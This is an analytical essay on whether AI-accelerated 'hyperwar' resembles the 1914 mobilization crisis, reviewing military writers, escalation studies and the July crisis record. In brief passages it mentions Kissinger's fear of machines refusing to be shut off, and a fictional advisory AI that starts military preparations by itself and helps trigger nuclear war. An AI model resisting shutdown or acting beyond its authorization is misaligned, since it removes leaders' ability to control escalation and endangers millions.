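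They also say that robots need energy and ammunition but no food or field hospitals, and that every system can copy what another learns. They expect that a drone that specializes in attacking air defences could fight other aircraft expertly as soon as someone swapped its software.

Some of the evidence for human weakness is poor. Allen and Husain cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on judges who decided appeals badly when they were short of glucose, but other researchers have since argued that the order of the cases could explain much of that result. Computers are faster than people whether or not the result holds, but it is harder to know whether quick decisions will also be good ones.

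Sam White (2026), in *Untying the OODA Loop*, doubts that acting faster will give armies an advantage. White argues that AI is turning Boyd's loop into a straight line, "Predict-Act", in which an algorithm forecasts an event and triggers a response once its confidence passes a set threshold. An enemy can deceive such a system, rare events can make it fail, and two such systems can react to each other until a crisis escalates out of control. Boyd's second step, orienting, is most at risk, and a force that misreads the situation gains nothing by acting on its mistake sooner.

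Allen and Husain leave some decisions to people. Husain told C4ISRNET, a military technology news site, in August 2017 that the choice to start hostilities "rests with them", and that a person might be needed to pull the trigger for the foreseeable future, particularly in peacetime and small conflicts. But in the same interview Husain expected the next war between major powers to begin with a cyber attack, and said machines could initiate it. Both statements can be true only if leaders give permission beforehand, without knowing exactly when or why the machine will act on it. Husain recognized that the balance is difficult, because a force with too little human control gives up safety and transparency, while one with too much becomes an easy target for a faster enemy.

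### An older word with a new meaning

Allen and Husain, whom people often credit with coining "hyperwar", wrote that it was "not a new term". They explained that in the Second World War it referred to a global war with many theatres at once. The US Air Force colonel John Warden gave it another meaning after the Gulf War of 1991. In a chapter of *The Future of Air Power* (1992), he called that war the first hyperwar, because stealth aircraft and precise bombs had let the American-led coalition hit Iraq's most important targets almost simultaneously. Another air force colonel, Richard Szafranski, wrote a chapter called "Parallel War and Hyperwar" for *Battlefield of the Future* (1995).

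In Warden's hyperwar, people still made the decisions. Allen and Husain kept the idea of striking everywhere at once and added automation, which is why *Hyperwar*, an introduction to the subject by the think tank American Security Project, says they "redefine" the word.

Warden wrote that hyperwar is very hard to defend against or absorb, so "the premium for striking first is higher than ever." A generation earlier, Schelling had warned of almost the same thing, which he called the "premium on haste". Schelling saw it as a reason to fear certain weapons, whereas Warden saw it as a reason to invest in them before other countries caught up. *On Hyperwar* repeats the call for investment but does not discuss the incentive to strike first.

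### How the idea spread

In a second article for the U.S. Naval Institute, in August 2018, Allen and Husain widened the definition of hyperwar to something that would come in almost equal parts from faster analysis of intelligence and from AI that helps commanders decide, with autonomous weapons as only one component. This made the idea easier for armed forces to accept, since a staff officer can use AI to sort reports without handing over any decision to fire.

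The second article also acknowledges a danger that the first omits. If machines are lost instead of soldiers and precise weapons kill fewer civilians, leaders may find wars easier to justify. Allen and Husain wrote that whether such campaigns would stay contained "remains to be seen". Leaders in this scenario choose a war because they expect it to be limited, which is closer to Vienna's decision to attack Serbia in 1914 than to an accidental clash between machines.

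Husain and Allen continued to give the same advice. AFCEA's *Hyperwar Is Coming Faster Than You Think* (2018) reports that, at a conference in San Diego in February 2018, Husain called for changes to how the Pentagon buys technology. A navy captain on the panel complained that China had put $2.1 billion into an AI centre and the United States had none. According to MeriTalk (2018), a committee led by Allen said in a report on adapting NATO that the next world war could be a hyperwar and that North Korea, China and Russia were working towards it. In a 2021 talk summarized by NSI, Allen still wanted American strategy to centre on moving quickly through the OODA loop. The notice for the talk, *AI Will Change War* (2021), also called for safer and more explainable systems.

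Chinese officers had been writing along similar lines. In *Battlefield Singularity*, a 2017 study of Chinese military AI, the American analyst Elsa Kania found that some Chinese military thinkers expected a point at which commanders could no longer keep up and would have to leave much of the fighting to machines. This point, the battlefield singularity, is the threshold an army would cross to reach hyperwar. These thinkers had been impressed when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a champion Go player in 2016. China's 2019 defence white paper said only that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon".

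American and Chinese advocates of faster adoption can therefore each cite the other as the reason to hurry, which is the security dilemma Scharre described. But a prediction by some officers is weak evidence of what their government will let its weapons do.

American policy has pursued faster warfare while keeping humans in command. The Pentagon has been building a network, Joint All-Domain Command and Control, to share data almost instantly among forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. Its rules on autonomous weapons require "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which allows a weapon to pick its own target after a person has activated it. AI helped identify and prioritize thousands of targets in the American strikes on Iran in 2026, according to CNAS's *Project Maven* (2026).

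Recent military writing puts more weight on what people do before the fighting starts. In *Humanity's Last Order*, James Lacey (2026) thinks artificial general intelligence could push war beyond the speed of human thought. Victory would then depend on how clearly commanders had stated their intentions and how well officers had learned to understand AI. White worries far more about speed, but also wants commanders to prepare early by testing the algorithms, setting the confidence thresholds and building in circuit breakers. Scharre's objection, which he drew from the U-2 incident over Cuba, applies to both proposals, since leaders may no longer want what they decided in advance.

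### Groen's lancers

*On Hyperwar* never mentions 1914. Its examples of great changes in warfare are cavalry, the rifled musket and the German Blitzkrieg, which combined tanks, aircraft and radio. The 2018 article, Husain's interview and the American Security Project's introduction do not mention 1914 either. The hyperwar argument did not grow out of the First World War and does not depend on the July crisis.

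Lieutenant General Michael Groen made the comparison with 1914 on 6 November 2020, five weeks after becoming head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. He was speaking at *Enabling the 21st Century Operator* (2020), an online event held by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. "Let me start in 1914," Groen said. He said the soldiers of that year were "citizens of the Industrial Age" who had seen engines and talked on telephones, yet cavalrymen with lances were charging machine guns. Jordan Smith reported for MeriTalk the same day that Groen's first priority was to avoid "lancers riding into machine guns or the Information Age equivalent of that."

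Groen's modern equivalent was a headquarters that plans in the traditional way against an enemy that uses AI. Groen, a former intelligence officer, described briefing commanders from day-old charts that no longer matched what the enemy was doing. Small units went into dangerous places without current intelligence. When they came under fire, they often had to radio for support and wait while a higher command worked out how to provide it. Groen said American forces could usually survive this against the Iraqi army or the Taliban, but not against a modern opponent. Groen proposed automating slow staff work, but said this would not solve everything.

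Groen was discussing how armies lose battles, although the Breaking Defense headline, "Can AI Prevent Another 1914?", sounds like a warning about how wars begin. People who compare AI with railway mobilization are thinking of the five weeks before the fighting, when haste supposedly left governments no time to stop. That comparison is a reason to slow the machines down. Groen was thinking of the weeks after the fighting started, when soldiers died because their commanders had not grasped what new weapons could do, which is a reason to buy the machines sooner.

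The two are compatible, since a country can stumble into a war through haste and then fight it with outdated methods. Groen's example is also an odd one for an argument about speed, because a cavalry charge was the fastest attack available in 1914. The lancers' problem was their method. The comparison supports adopting new technology but gives no particular support to faster decisions. Breaking Defense itself names 1940 as the classic case of deciding faster. France had more tanks than Germany, and most of them were better armed, but German commanders had radios and made decisions faster, while most French tank commanders had to use signal flags.

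The Diplomat's *Military AI in Deep Learning We Trust* (2020) accepted Groen's basic point but questioned the timing. Software was still unreliable at recognizing targets in radar images and translating intercepted messages, and the armed services had not agreed on common data formats. These objections were fair in 2020, but the use of AI to find targets in Iran suggests that they are much weaker now.

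### The fighting of August 1914

Cavalry did charge modern weapons that month. At Haelen in Belgium, on 12 August, German horsemen repeatedly attacked Belgian troops fighting on foot with rifles and machine guns, and lost several hundred men. At Élouges on 24 August, British cavalry, including the 9th Lancers, rode at German infantry and guns until a wire fence stopped them. The British lost more than 200 men.

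These charges were a tiny part of the fighting. Cavalry spent most of its time scouting and screening the armies behind it. British cavalrymen carried the same rifle as the infantry and had trained to fight on foot. The heaviest losses were among the infantry. About 27,000 French soldiers died on 22 August alone, the deadliest day in French history. Groen also spoke of infantry charging with bayonets, which is much closer to what happened.

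French and German infantry regiments each had six machine guns, so soldiers had not simply overlooked the weapon. European officers had also studied the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, which Warden lists among the lessons that armies ignored, with severe consequences. Many of them noticed the slaughter but also saw that Japan had attacked and won, and concluded that determined infantry could still succeed. Warden wanted armies to learn from a single war without waiting for ten more like it, but the officers of 1914 had done roughly that and drawn the wrong lesson.

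The French were not slow on 22 August either. Their commander, Joseph Joffre, ordered an advance into the Ardennes because he believed the Germans there were weak. French columns ran into strong German forces in the morning fog, and in several places the infantry attacked before its artillery could help. Quicker orders would only have brought the French under German fire sooner. Better information might have saved many of them, so the battle supports Groen's complaint about stale intelligence more than the call for speed.

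The Battle of the Marne, in early September, would have been a better example for Groen than the lancers, because there a commander really did lose touch with events. Moltke was directing the German armies from Luxembourg, far behind his right wing, and wireless messages could take most of a day to get through. On 8 September he sent a staff officer, Richard Hentsch, by car to find out what was happening. Hentsch found a gap between the two armies on the right, and the next day they began to retreat. Joffre, meanwhile, was using the telephone and the railways to move troops towards Paris. Slow communications were only one of Germany's problems, and historians still argue over whether the retreat was necessary.

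By November 1914 the armies faced each other in trenches from Switzerland to the North Sea. Both sides had machine guns and quick-firing artillery, which mainly helped the defender, and neither could break through. If military AI spreads to both sides in the same way, the result could be another deadlock with heavy losses, rather than the quick victories that *On Hyperwar* predicts for the more automated force.

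Advocates of hyperwar can reasonably reply that stalemate was the best outcome available to an army that had kept up, and that an army without machine guns or modern artillery would have lost. At Omdurman in Sudan, in 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army equipped with both killed about 10,000 of its opponents and lost fewer than fifty dead. In August 1914, German heavy howitzers smashed forts at Liège that Belgium had built a generation earlier, and the last fort fell on 16 August. Generals who remembered Liège would not want to show restraint if it left them facing a better-armed enemy.

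The reply justifies keeping pace with a rival's weapons, but it doesn't settle when a government should let its own weapons act. France entered the 1914 crisis with some of the best field guns in Europe but still held its troops back from the border.

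## How escalation studies and statesmen use 1914

Scharre barely mentions the July crisis, and Allen and Husain do not mention it at all. Several studies of escalation rely on the Cold War rather than 1914, even though such studies deal with how crises turn into wars and so seem more likely to compare AI with railway mobilization. The writers who do bring up 1914 seldom make Taylor's argument about war by timetable.

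Michael O'Hanlon, a defence analyst at the Brookings Institution, uses German war planning as his first example in the institution's *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war*. Johnny Walker, a US Navy submarine officer, marked the centenary of the First World War with *On Robots and the Guns of August* (2014), published in War on the Rocks. Its title echoes Tuchman's *The Guns of August*. Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, compared the United States and China with the powers of 1914 in an interview with *The Economist*. Bove (2023) reported his remarks in *Fortune* under a headline that quoted the comparison.

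Some other works on how AI could start or widen a war do not use the July crisis. One is *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), a paper by the historian Niall Ferguson for Stanford University's Hoover Institution. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), by the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer, calls for a ban on autonomous weapons. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018), by Nathan Leys, then a law student at Yale, works through five imaginary crises. *The Machine Beneath* (2018), by three American officers, Price, Walker and Wiley, tells a story about a flash war. Another is *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* by Michael Horowitz, whose comparison of autonomous and ordinary weapons Scharre borrowed.

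The numbers in the table are those of the five claims that make up the timetable account.

| Work | Use of 1914 | Claims it relies on | Cited for the history | Conclusion about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings (O'Hanlon) | Railways and industry made Germany overconfident | Moving first brought a large advantage (1), but only as a mistaken belief | Nobody | A lead in AI will not make quick victory predictable |
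| War on the Rocks (Johnny Walker) | Rigid schedules and the promise of quick victory led to disaster | Moving first brought a large advantage (1), again as a mistaken belief; plans could not be altered (2) | Articles by Frank Hoffman and Graham Allison, but no historian | Unmanned systems should mainly deter, defend and gather intelligence |
| Bove (Kissinger) | Rivals had little room for concession | None directly | Nobody | Leaders must show restraint |
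| Ferguson | None | None | – | The United States and China need an arms control agreement |
| Altmann and Sauer | None | None | – | States should ban autonomous weapons |
| Leys | None | None | – | Autonomy can calm a crisis or make it worse |
| Price and colleagues | None | None | – | AI that advises leaders needs rules too |
| *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* | The year Germany sent submarines to war | None | – | The danger depends on how sure states are that they could retaliate |

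Three of the eight works use the comparison with 1914, but eight works are too few to show how common it is in such a large literature. None of the three men who use it cites a historian of the July crisis or claims outright that governments blundered into a war they did not want, which was the lesson most readers took from Tuchman. The fullest comparison between railways and a new technology is still Gavin's, which is about cyber weapons.

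### Railways and the hope of a quick victory

O'Hanlon argues that wars often begin because an attacker thinks it has found a way to win quickly and easily, usually with a technology it has mastered before its enemy. Scholars call the expectation of a quick result the short-war belief. He says Germany's excellent railways and productive arms industry persuaded its leaders that they could beat France fast and then turn on Russia. Germany lost after four years of war and ten million deaths.

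He warns that AI could encourage the same mistake. It speeds up fighting and could help an attacker disable command systems, so a government might believe it could eliminate the enemy's leadership at the start and avoid a long war.

The leaders in this argument choose to fight because they want the war and expect to win it, so circuit breakers and hotlines would do little to restrain them. Doubts about the plan might restrain them, and O'Hanlon tries to raise such doubts.

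The German example fits his argument less well than he suggests. France had more railway lines to the Franco-German border than Germany did, so Germany had no obvious lead over France in the technology that supposedly made it overconfident. Schlieffen's plan came from fear as well as confidence, since Germany had fewer men than its enemies and could not count on winning a long war.

O'Hanlon's other examples include Hitler, who sent troops into the Soviet Union in 1941 without winter coats, the American wars in Vietnam and Iraq, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. He admits that quick victories sometimes happen. One came in 1870, when Prussia and its allies used railways to assemble their armies faster than France and defeated or trapped the main French forces within about six weeks. The German officers of 1914 had studied the war of 1870 all their careers, and their belief in a quick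 victory rested on that success. A country that won one short war with AI could likewise expect to win the next one quickly.

The American war against Iran in 2026 could support either lesson. An optimist could point to press reports, cited by Ferguson, that AI helped American forces strike more than 2,000 targets in four days, though Ferguson thinks such reports exaggerate what AI contributed. A sceptic could reply, as Ferguson does, that Iran still closed the Strait of Hormuz, mostly with threats and a small number of drones and mines.

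Walker's article for War on the Rocks comes closer to the timetable account. He imagines a conflict between the United States and China in which each side wants to destroy the other's sensors and command links before losing its own. He likens plans for these "blinding strikes" to Germany's rigid mobilization schedule, and says that they make the fourteen days of mobilization "seem like an eternity" and that diplomats might have time for only a few phone calls.

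The German railways needed roughly fourteen days for mobilization, but governments had much less time to negotiate, since only two days separated the Russian and German orders. The gap between 1914 and Walker's scenario is still wide, though narrower than he suggests.

Walker worries most that unmanned weapons would make wars easier to start. A president who has to send Americans into danger has a reason to hesitate, and Walker wants to keep that reason. The July crisis is an awkward example for this argument, because every continental government that mobilized in 1914 had the same reason to hesitate and still put an enormous number of its own men at risk.

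He advises using unmanned systems mainly for deterrence, defence and intelligence. If an enemy's first attack destroys machines but kills few people, he adds, the public may be less angry and leaders can keep their war aims limited. He concedes that many systems built for defence would also be useful in an attack. An opponent would have to guess which use the owner intended. Schelling made a similar point about armies calling up reservists.

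### Kissinger and the room for concession

In an interview shortly before his hundredth birthday, Kissinger described a "classic pre-World War I situation", meaning that neither the United States nor China could concede much politically, so any disturbance might lead to catastrophe. In the remarks that Bove quotes, he was talking about diplomacy and did not mention railways or mobilization.

He mentioned AI as a difference between the present and the past. He said that two powers in this position would historically have fought, but that nuclear weapons and AI had made this "not a normal circumstance" because a war could now be so destructive. He also feared that machines might one day refuse to let people shut them off, a possibility that the railways of 1914 do not help us assess.

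The July crisis does not fit his description very well. Serbia had room to make concessions and did, but Austria-Hungary did not want a compromise and had worded its demands so that Serbia would refuse. Because leaders can limit room to manoeuvre on purpose, the example suggests asking whether each government in a Taiwan crisis would accept a compromise if the other offered one.

Kissinger also compared AI with things other than the outbreak of war in 1914. In his first essay on AI, in 2018, he suggested, as Ferguson recounts, that the achievements of the Enlightenment might meet the same fate as the Incas when they met the Spanish. He later turned to nuclear weapons as a comparison in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, written with the political scientist Graham Allison. Kissinger and Allison (2023) asked whether AI could erode nuclear deterrence, and whether it could let small groups make viruses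 that kill on a scale once possible only for great powers. Those questions concern what AI might destroy, rather than how a government might lose control of a mobilization.

### Ferguson's atomic comparison

Ferguson wrote a well-known history of the First World War, *The Pity of War* (1998), but his Hoover paper mentions 1914 only once, as the year the United States founded the Federal Trade Commission. He compares the rivalry between the United States and China with the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, and the leading American AI companies with the five Mafia families in *The Godfather*.

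Ferguson's argument starts from Mythos, a model built by the American company Anthropic that proved extremely good at finding security flaws. One of them had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system that runs firewalls. Ferguson reckoned in June 2026 that the United States would have such a tool for at least six months before China did. He thought Chinese leaders might reasonably fear an American cyberattack and decide to act first. Their most obvious move would be to take control of the waters around Taiwan, where factories make nearly all of the world's most advanced chips. China could begin by insisting on its right to collect customs duties on Taiwanese imports and challenging the United States to stop it, and might not need to invade.

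Ferguson calls this pre-emption, but much of the reasoning is preventive, because he believes China runs a greater risk the longer it waits. German generals thought the same of Germany in 1914, as Russia rearmed. Historians find this motive, among others, in the July crisis, which Ferguson does not mention.

The atomic comparison gives Ferguson's prediction less support. The Soviet Union was far behind in 1945 and had good reason to be afraid, yet it did not go to war to end the American monopoly. It built its own bomb and tested it in August 1949. Ferguson gives much of the credit to President Truman's restraint and sees little sign of the same restraint in Washington now. He may be right, but his forecast then depends on the present being unlike the period he compares it with.

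His remedy, an agreement between the United States and China to limit advanced AI, has a similar problem. He expects China to be interested because it is behind, but he acknowledges that the Soviet Union refused to discuss limits on its nuclear forces until it had caught up.

Ferguson uses the word "mobilization" once in a way that recalls 1914. Shyam Sankar, an executive at Palantir, which supplies software to the Pentagon, wants American forces to receive new AI models within thirty days of their public release. Ferguson calls this a plan for "AI mobilization" and wonders how Beijing will see it. Schelling asked the same kind of question about Russia's mobilization in 1914, which might have been a precaution but looked like a threat. The comparison is limited because installing new software does not move an army closer to a border.

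### Lessons from the Cold War

Altmann and Sauer say explicitly that they draw on Cold War lessons. They take their test of crisis stability from a 1985 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which singled out weapons that put leaders under pressure to attack before they have reliable information. Missiles with several warheads are the standard example. One could destroy several enemy missiles on the ground, so each side had reason to fire before it lost its own.

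They expect swarms of autonomous weapons to create similar pressure. If two hostile swarms operated close together in a crisis, their software would have a fraction of a second to respond to signs of attack. A glint of sunlight, a sudden turn or a malfunction could look like the start of an attack, and a swarm that waited to check might not survive. The pressure arises only when both sides have such weapons.

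Altmann and Sauer also describe how swarms could cause a deliberate war. Small drones would be cheap, would not put the attacker's soldiers at risk and could come from many directions at once, which makes them hard to stop. A government might therefore see a large advantage in striking first. Swarms might also threaten the antennas, sensors and missile launchers that nuclear forces depend on. Even if an attacker doubted that such a strike would work, the possibility would make a nuclear-armed opponent more nervous.

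The Cold War is a better example of the first of these dangers than 1914 is. Computers and sensors gave false warnings of nuclear attack, and officers had minutes to decide whether to believe them. Nothing in the July crisis closely resembles this. When Germany declared war on France on 3 August, it falsely claimed that French airmen had bombed German railways, but its army was already carrying out the plan to attack.

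None of the Cold War false alarms led to war, which limits their value as evidence. They show that machines can be wrong about an attack and that people can catch the error, but because people caught it each time, we cannot tell from these cases how often they would fail. In 1914 war did break out, but historians dispute whether anything about it was accidental.

To keep people involved, Altmann and Sauer propose a treaty that bans autonomous weapons. Cheating would be hard to detect, because a remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one can look identical, and switching between the two may take one click in the software. They therefore suggest that each weapon carry a secure recorder, which they call a "glass box", to log the data passing between the weapon and its operator. Investigators could ask for the records after a suspicious attack, which might expose a violation but would not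 prevent one during a crisis.

They conclude that "some remainder of human slowness is a good thing." But in the July 1914 crisis, governments had five weeks and made most of their decisions at the speed of letters and telegrams, and they still went to war. Slowness is worth having because it gives leaders a chance to stop, but they also have to want to stop.

Horowitz's article "When Speed Kills" (2019) uses "examples from military history" to examine arms races, deterrence and escalation. In a talk on the article, summarized in GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, he concentrated on the speed of autonomous weapons and the loss of human control. He has also pointed out that fighting at machine speed can hasten defeat as well as victory. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, leaders of nuclear states who feared a quick defeat might automate their ability to strike first.

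In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz develops this fear and then gives reasons to doubt it. A government that expects to lose a conventional war within hours may let officers launch nuclear weapons without further approval, or plan to launch as soon as it receives a warning. But armed forces want systems that work, and leaders dislike giving up control over escalation. Faster detection of missiles could also give leaders more time to think.

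Horowitz expects the outcome to depend mainly on second-strike capability, a state's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A state that trusts its ability to retaliate has little reason to risk using unreliable software. North Korea or Pakistan might be more tempted to take that risk. This reasoning is also useful for thinking about Germany in 1914, although Horowitz does not apply it there. German planners believed that a late start could ruin their only war plan, so they had little confidence that they could safely wait.

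Horowitz uses 1914 only once, to show how long a technology can take to live up to early promises. He notes that the inventor Robert Fulton offered the submarine to the British Admiralty about a century before Germany used it in the First World War. The example has nothing to do with haste, and is closer to Groen's complaint about the lancers than to an argument about the outbreak of war.

### Imagined crises

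To study how autonomous weapons would affect bargaining between governments, Leys built his five scenarios from real incidents. In the first, a Russian air-defence battery in Syria shoots down a Turkish military jet. Russia blames a fault in the battery's autonomous targeting system, and nobody can check the claim. Turkey, a member of NATO, demands American military action. Leys suggests that the United States could treat the attack as a possible accident and avoid a war with Russia, though he admits that leaders might hold Russia responsible anyway.

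An excuse to avoid war only helps a government that is looking for one. Austria-Hungary had such an excuse on 13 July 1914, when Friedrich von Wiesner, the official it had sent to investigate the assassination, reported that he had found no evidence of the Serbian government's involvement. Its ministers went ahead with the ultimatum anyway.

In another scenario, an autonomous American aircraft rams a Chinese drone to protect a piloted fighter. Leys thinks that losing a machine would anger the public less than a pilot's death, but that governments would also send out more patrols because each one risked less. He therefore expects such crises to become more likely but less dangerous. His evidence is slight. He notes that Americans were angrier in 2016 when Iran detained ten of their sailors than when China seized one of their underwater drones. Better evidence came later, in June 2019, when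 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that the likely deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

Leys is more worried about weapons that nobody can recall. His last scenario begins when an autonomous American aircraft fires on a Chinese air-defence system, and the two countries then destroy much of each other's communications. Two weeks later they agree to a ceasefire, but the message does not reach American robot submarines, which sink a Chinese cruiser. American officials have to admit they cannot stop the submarines, and China abandons the talks. Leys draws on Schelling's point that a threat works only if the other side believes the violence will end when it complies.

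He also considers why a state might give up control on purpose. American soldiers in South Korea reassure their hosts partly because an invader would have to kill them, which would almost certainly bring the United States into the war. Destroying robots would not have the same effect. To make its promise believable without soldiers, the United States could program its weapons to attack once enough North Korean troops had crossed the border, and to cut contact with their commanders so that no one could call them off. Leys notes that a software fault or a large military exercise might then start a war. In the timetable account, plans cannot be stopped because moving an army by rail is difficult, whereas these weapons would be deliberately designed so that nobody could stop them.

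Leys never mentions the July crisis, but it has probably influenced his work indirectly. He relies on Schelling and the political scientist Robert Jervis, who both had 1914 in mind when they wrote about how states alarm one another. Leys's scenarios do not, however, depend on Schelling's claims about Russian trains. For example, a submarine that cannot receive news of a ceasefire would be dangerous even if those claims were wrong.

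The story by Price and colleagues comes nearest to the timetable account, though they do not mention 1914 either. Their examples of miscalculation are Hannibal, who expected Rome to seek peace after a few defeats, and Saddam Hussein, who did not expect the United States to fight over Kuwait. The story is set on 17 May 2024, six years after they wrote it. In it, China and the United States each have an AI system that analyses intelligence and advises the country's leaders. Neither system can fire a weapon, but China has allowed its system to begin preparations by itself, such as readying supplies, cyber forces and satellites.

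At 4.35 in the morning, a Vietnamese fishing boat sinks a Chinese vessel carrying secret weapons. Twelve minutes later, the American system reports that Chinese logistics networks are starting up and satellites are changing orbit. It suggests that China may be about to seize islands held by American allies. American leaders order a show of force at 5.15. The Chinese system classifies this as preparation for an attack and recommends striking first. Chinese leaders agree at 5.20. The American system then recommends a limited nuclear strike, and by 6.24 the fighting is over and millions of people are dead.

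Leaders on both sides approved every attack in the story. The trouble began with preparations that nobody had specifically ordered that morning, which the other side could not tell apart from the first stage of an attack. Russia's period preparatory to war had a similar effect when German intelligence detected it in July 1914, but Russian ministers had chosen to begin it. If an AI system could take such steps alone, a state might start to mobilize without any leader deciding to.

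A story cannot show how likely this is, and the leaders in this one are very quick to accept advice that could kill millions. Price and colleagues defend this assumption with an example from finance. The Man Group, an investment firm, at first did not let an AI trading system handle clients' money because its engineers could not explain the trades. The firm changed its mind after the system made steady profits in tests, and by 2017 AI was helping to manage more than $12 billion. Leaders might come to trust an AI military adviser in the same way, but a government facing nuclear war would have no past results to judge it by, unlike an investment firm, which has thousands.

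Price and colleagues want international rules for AI that advises on strategy as well as for autonomous weapons. Their ideas include building delays into such systems and having them recommend contacting the adversary at each step. Contact would probably have saved the leaders in the story, who never spoke to each other. It might not be enough in a real crisis, since the Kaiser and the Tsar exchanged telegrams throughout the last days of July 1914 while their governments prepared for war.

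## Whether leaders could still stop the war once mobilization began

In his book *Diplomacy* (1994), Kissinger made a stronger claim about 1914 than in his later interview, blaming the war on a political and military "doomsday machine". Herwig (2011), in *"Military Doomsday Machine"?*, replies that no such machine existed. He argues that in each capital a group of no more than about a dozen people considered the options and chose war, and he calls the argument from timetables "specious".

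Whether he is right depends on what "losing control" means. It could mean that leaders in 1914 could not recall an order once it had gone out, that they did not know what their own plans entailed, or that they knew and could still give orders but had only bad choices left. A government can be in any one of these situations without the others, and the evidence for each comes from different days and different capitals.

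### The Kaiser and Moltke on 1 August

The best evidence that nobody could alter the plans comes from Berlin on the evening of 1 August. The Kaiser had just signed the mobilization order when a telegram arrived from Prince Lichnowsky, the German ambassador in London, saying that Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, would keep Britain neutral and guarantee that France stayed out of the war if Germany did not attack France. The Kaiser was delighted and told Moltke to march the whole army east.

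Moltke refused. He said that a deployment took a year of work and that nobody could improvise one. The Kaiser answered that Moltke's uncle, who had beaten France in 1870, would have given him a different reply.

Moltke was probably right that the army could not be redirected east that week, since the general staff no longer kept an eastern timetable. Hermann von Staabs, a former head of the staff's railway section, disagreed. According to Tuchman's *The Guns of August*, he took Moltke's answer as a slur on the railway planners and published a book after the war arguing that, with notice on 1 August, they could have put four of the seven German armies on the eastern front by 15 August. Staabs was defending his old department, and nobody could test his claim. Even his plan would have taken two weeks and left three armies in the west.

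The Kaiser's next decision gets less attention. A German division at Trier was due to occupy Luxembourg that night, and Bethmann objected that this would ruin the British offer. Over Moltke's protests, the Kaiser had an aide send an order to halt. A small party had already crossed the border to seize a railway station, but about half an hour later a second party drove up and called it back. Moltke went home in despair and refused to sign the written version of the order.

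Goertz and Levy record in *Causal explanation, necessary conditions, and case studies* that Moltke objected and was overruled, and that Germany telegraphed its acceptance to London. Germany said that the trains to the French frontier would have to keep running, but promised that its troops would not cross the frontier before 7 p.m. on 3 August if Britain agreed by then. Late that night, King George V sent a message explaining that Lichnowsky had misunderstood Grey. The Kaiser told Moltke to do as he liked, and German troops occupied Luxembourg the next day.

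The Kaiser could not change where the army was going, but he could stop it at the border for an evening, and his government thought it could hold it there for two days. Germany could hardly have waited much longer without giving up the surprise attack on Liège, since Belgium had begun mobilizing on 31 July and could strengthen the fortress. The plan to surprise Liège therefore constrained German leaders much more than the number of trains did, because the trains could have finished their journeys and left the army waiting near the frontier.

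The civilians also hardly knew about this constraint. Bethmann knew about the march through Belgium, but he apparently heard of the attack on Liège only on 31 July. He had spent the previous week trying to keep Britain neutral and make Russia appear the aggressor. Both aims required patience, but the German army's plan left almost no time to wait.

### The Tsar's cancelled order

On 24 July Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, initially proposed what looked like a compromise, a partial mobilization in four military districts. General Nikolai Yanushkevich, who had been chief of staff for only a few months, agreed. General Sergei Dobrorolsky, who ran the mobilization section, objected that the army had no separate plan for this. If Germany then entered the war, the improvised movements would obstruct a general mobilization. By the time Sazonov fully grasped the problem, he had told other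 governments that a partial mobilization was likely.

On 29 July the generals persuaded the Tsar to approve general mobilization. Dobrorolsky collected the signatures of three ministers and took the order to the central telegraph office in St Petersburg, where clerks cleared the lines to send it across the empire. At about half past nine in the evening, Yanushkevich telephoned and told him to stop, because the Tsar had received a conciliatory telegram from the Kaiser and changed his mind. The order for partial mobilization went out around midnight instead.

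The generals tried again the next day. Yanushkevich asked Sazonov to telephone as soon as the Tsar gave in, and said he would then smash his own telephone and keep out of sight so that nobody could cancel the order a second time. Sazonov saw the Tsar that afternoon and argued for about an hour that war was coming and Russia had to be ready. The Tsar spoke of the thousands of men he would be sending to their deaths, hesitated, and agreed.

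Yanushkevich expected the Tsar to be able to halt general mobilization for at least some hours after ordering it, and this worried him. If he had believed that nobody could stop it, he would have had no need to smash his telephone. The pressure on the Tsar was also real, and people often tell this story to show generals overpowering a weak monarch.

The Tsar's change of mind on 29 July is weaker evidence that leaders could still stop the war than Herwig makes it. Herwig notes that both the Tsar and the Kaiser said "no" to war before advisers talked them round, which shows that they controlled the decision to begin. But the Tsar cancelled the general order before the clerks had sent it, so the episode is little evidence of whether he could have stopped an army already on the move. Two days later he told the Kaiser that it was "technically impossible" to halt Russia's preparations. In the same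 telegram he promised that his troops would do nothing provocative while talks with Austria-Hungary continued, so he thought he could keep the reservists from attacking even though he could not easily send them home.

Russian leaders had also been preparing for longer than the dispute over the two orders suggests. Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) emphasizes 24 and 25 July, when the Russian government decided on the period preparatory to war. Marc Trachtenberg, in the 2017 forum by Jervis and colleagues, adds that the Russians tried to keep these measures secret, which they would not have done if they had thought them harmless. On 30 July the French government urged Russia to announce that it was slowing its preparations but to continue them. Dobrorolsky later wrote that the decisions of 24 July had settled the matter and that the diplomacy afterwards was only theatre. Trachtenberg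 thinks this goes too far, since the Tsar interrupted this supposedly inevitable process five days later.

### Armies that mobilized and waited

Mobilizing by rail was not enough to carry a country into war, since Switzerland and the Netherlands both did it in 1914 and stayed out. Each called up its whole army at the start of August, roughly 200,000 men, moved it to the frontier and kept troops there for four years. Neither country wanted to attack anyone or had a plan that required it to.

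The great powers had built up their forces on a smaller scale in the winter of 1912–13, during the First Balkan War. Stevenson describes how Russia carried out a trial mobilization and then kept its oldest conscripts in uniform, which added 350,000 men to its standing army. By early 1913 the European armies together had nearly 750,000 more men under arms than usual. War did not follow, and in March Russia and Austria-Hungary agreed to send many of their extra troops home.

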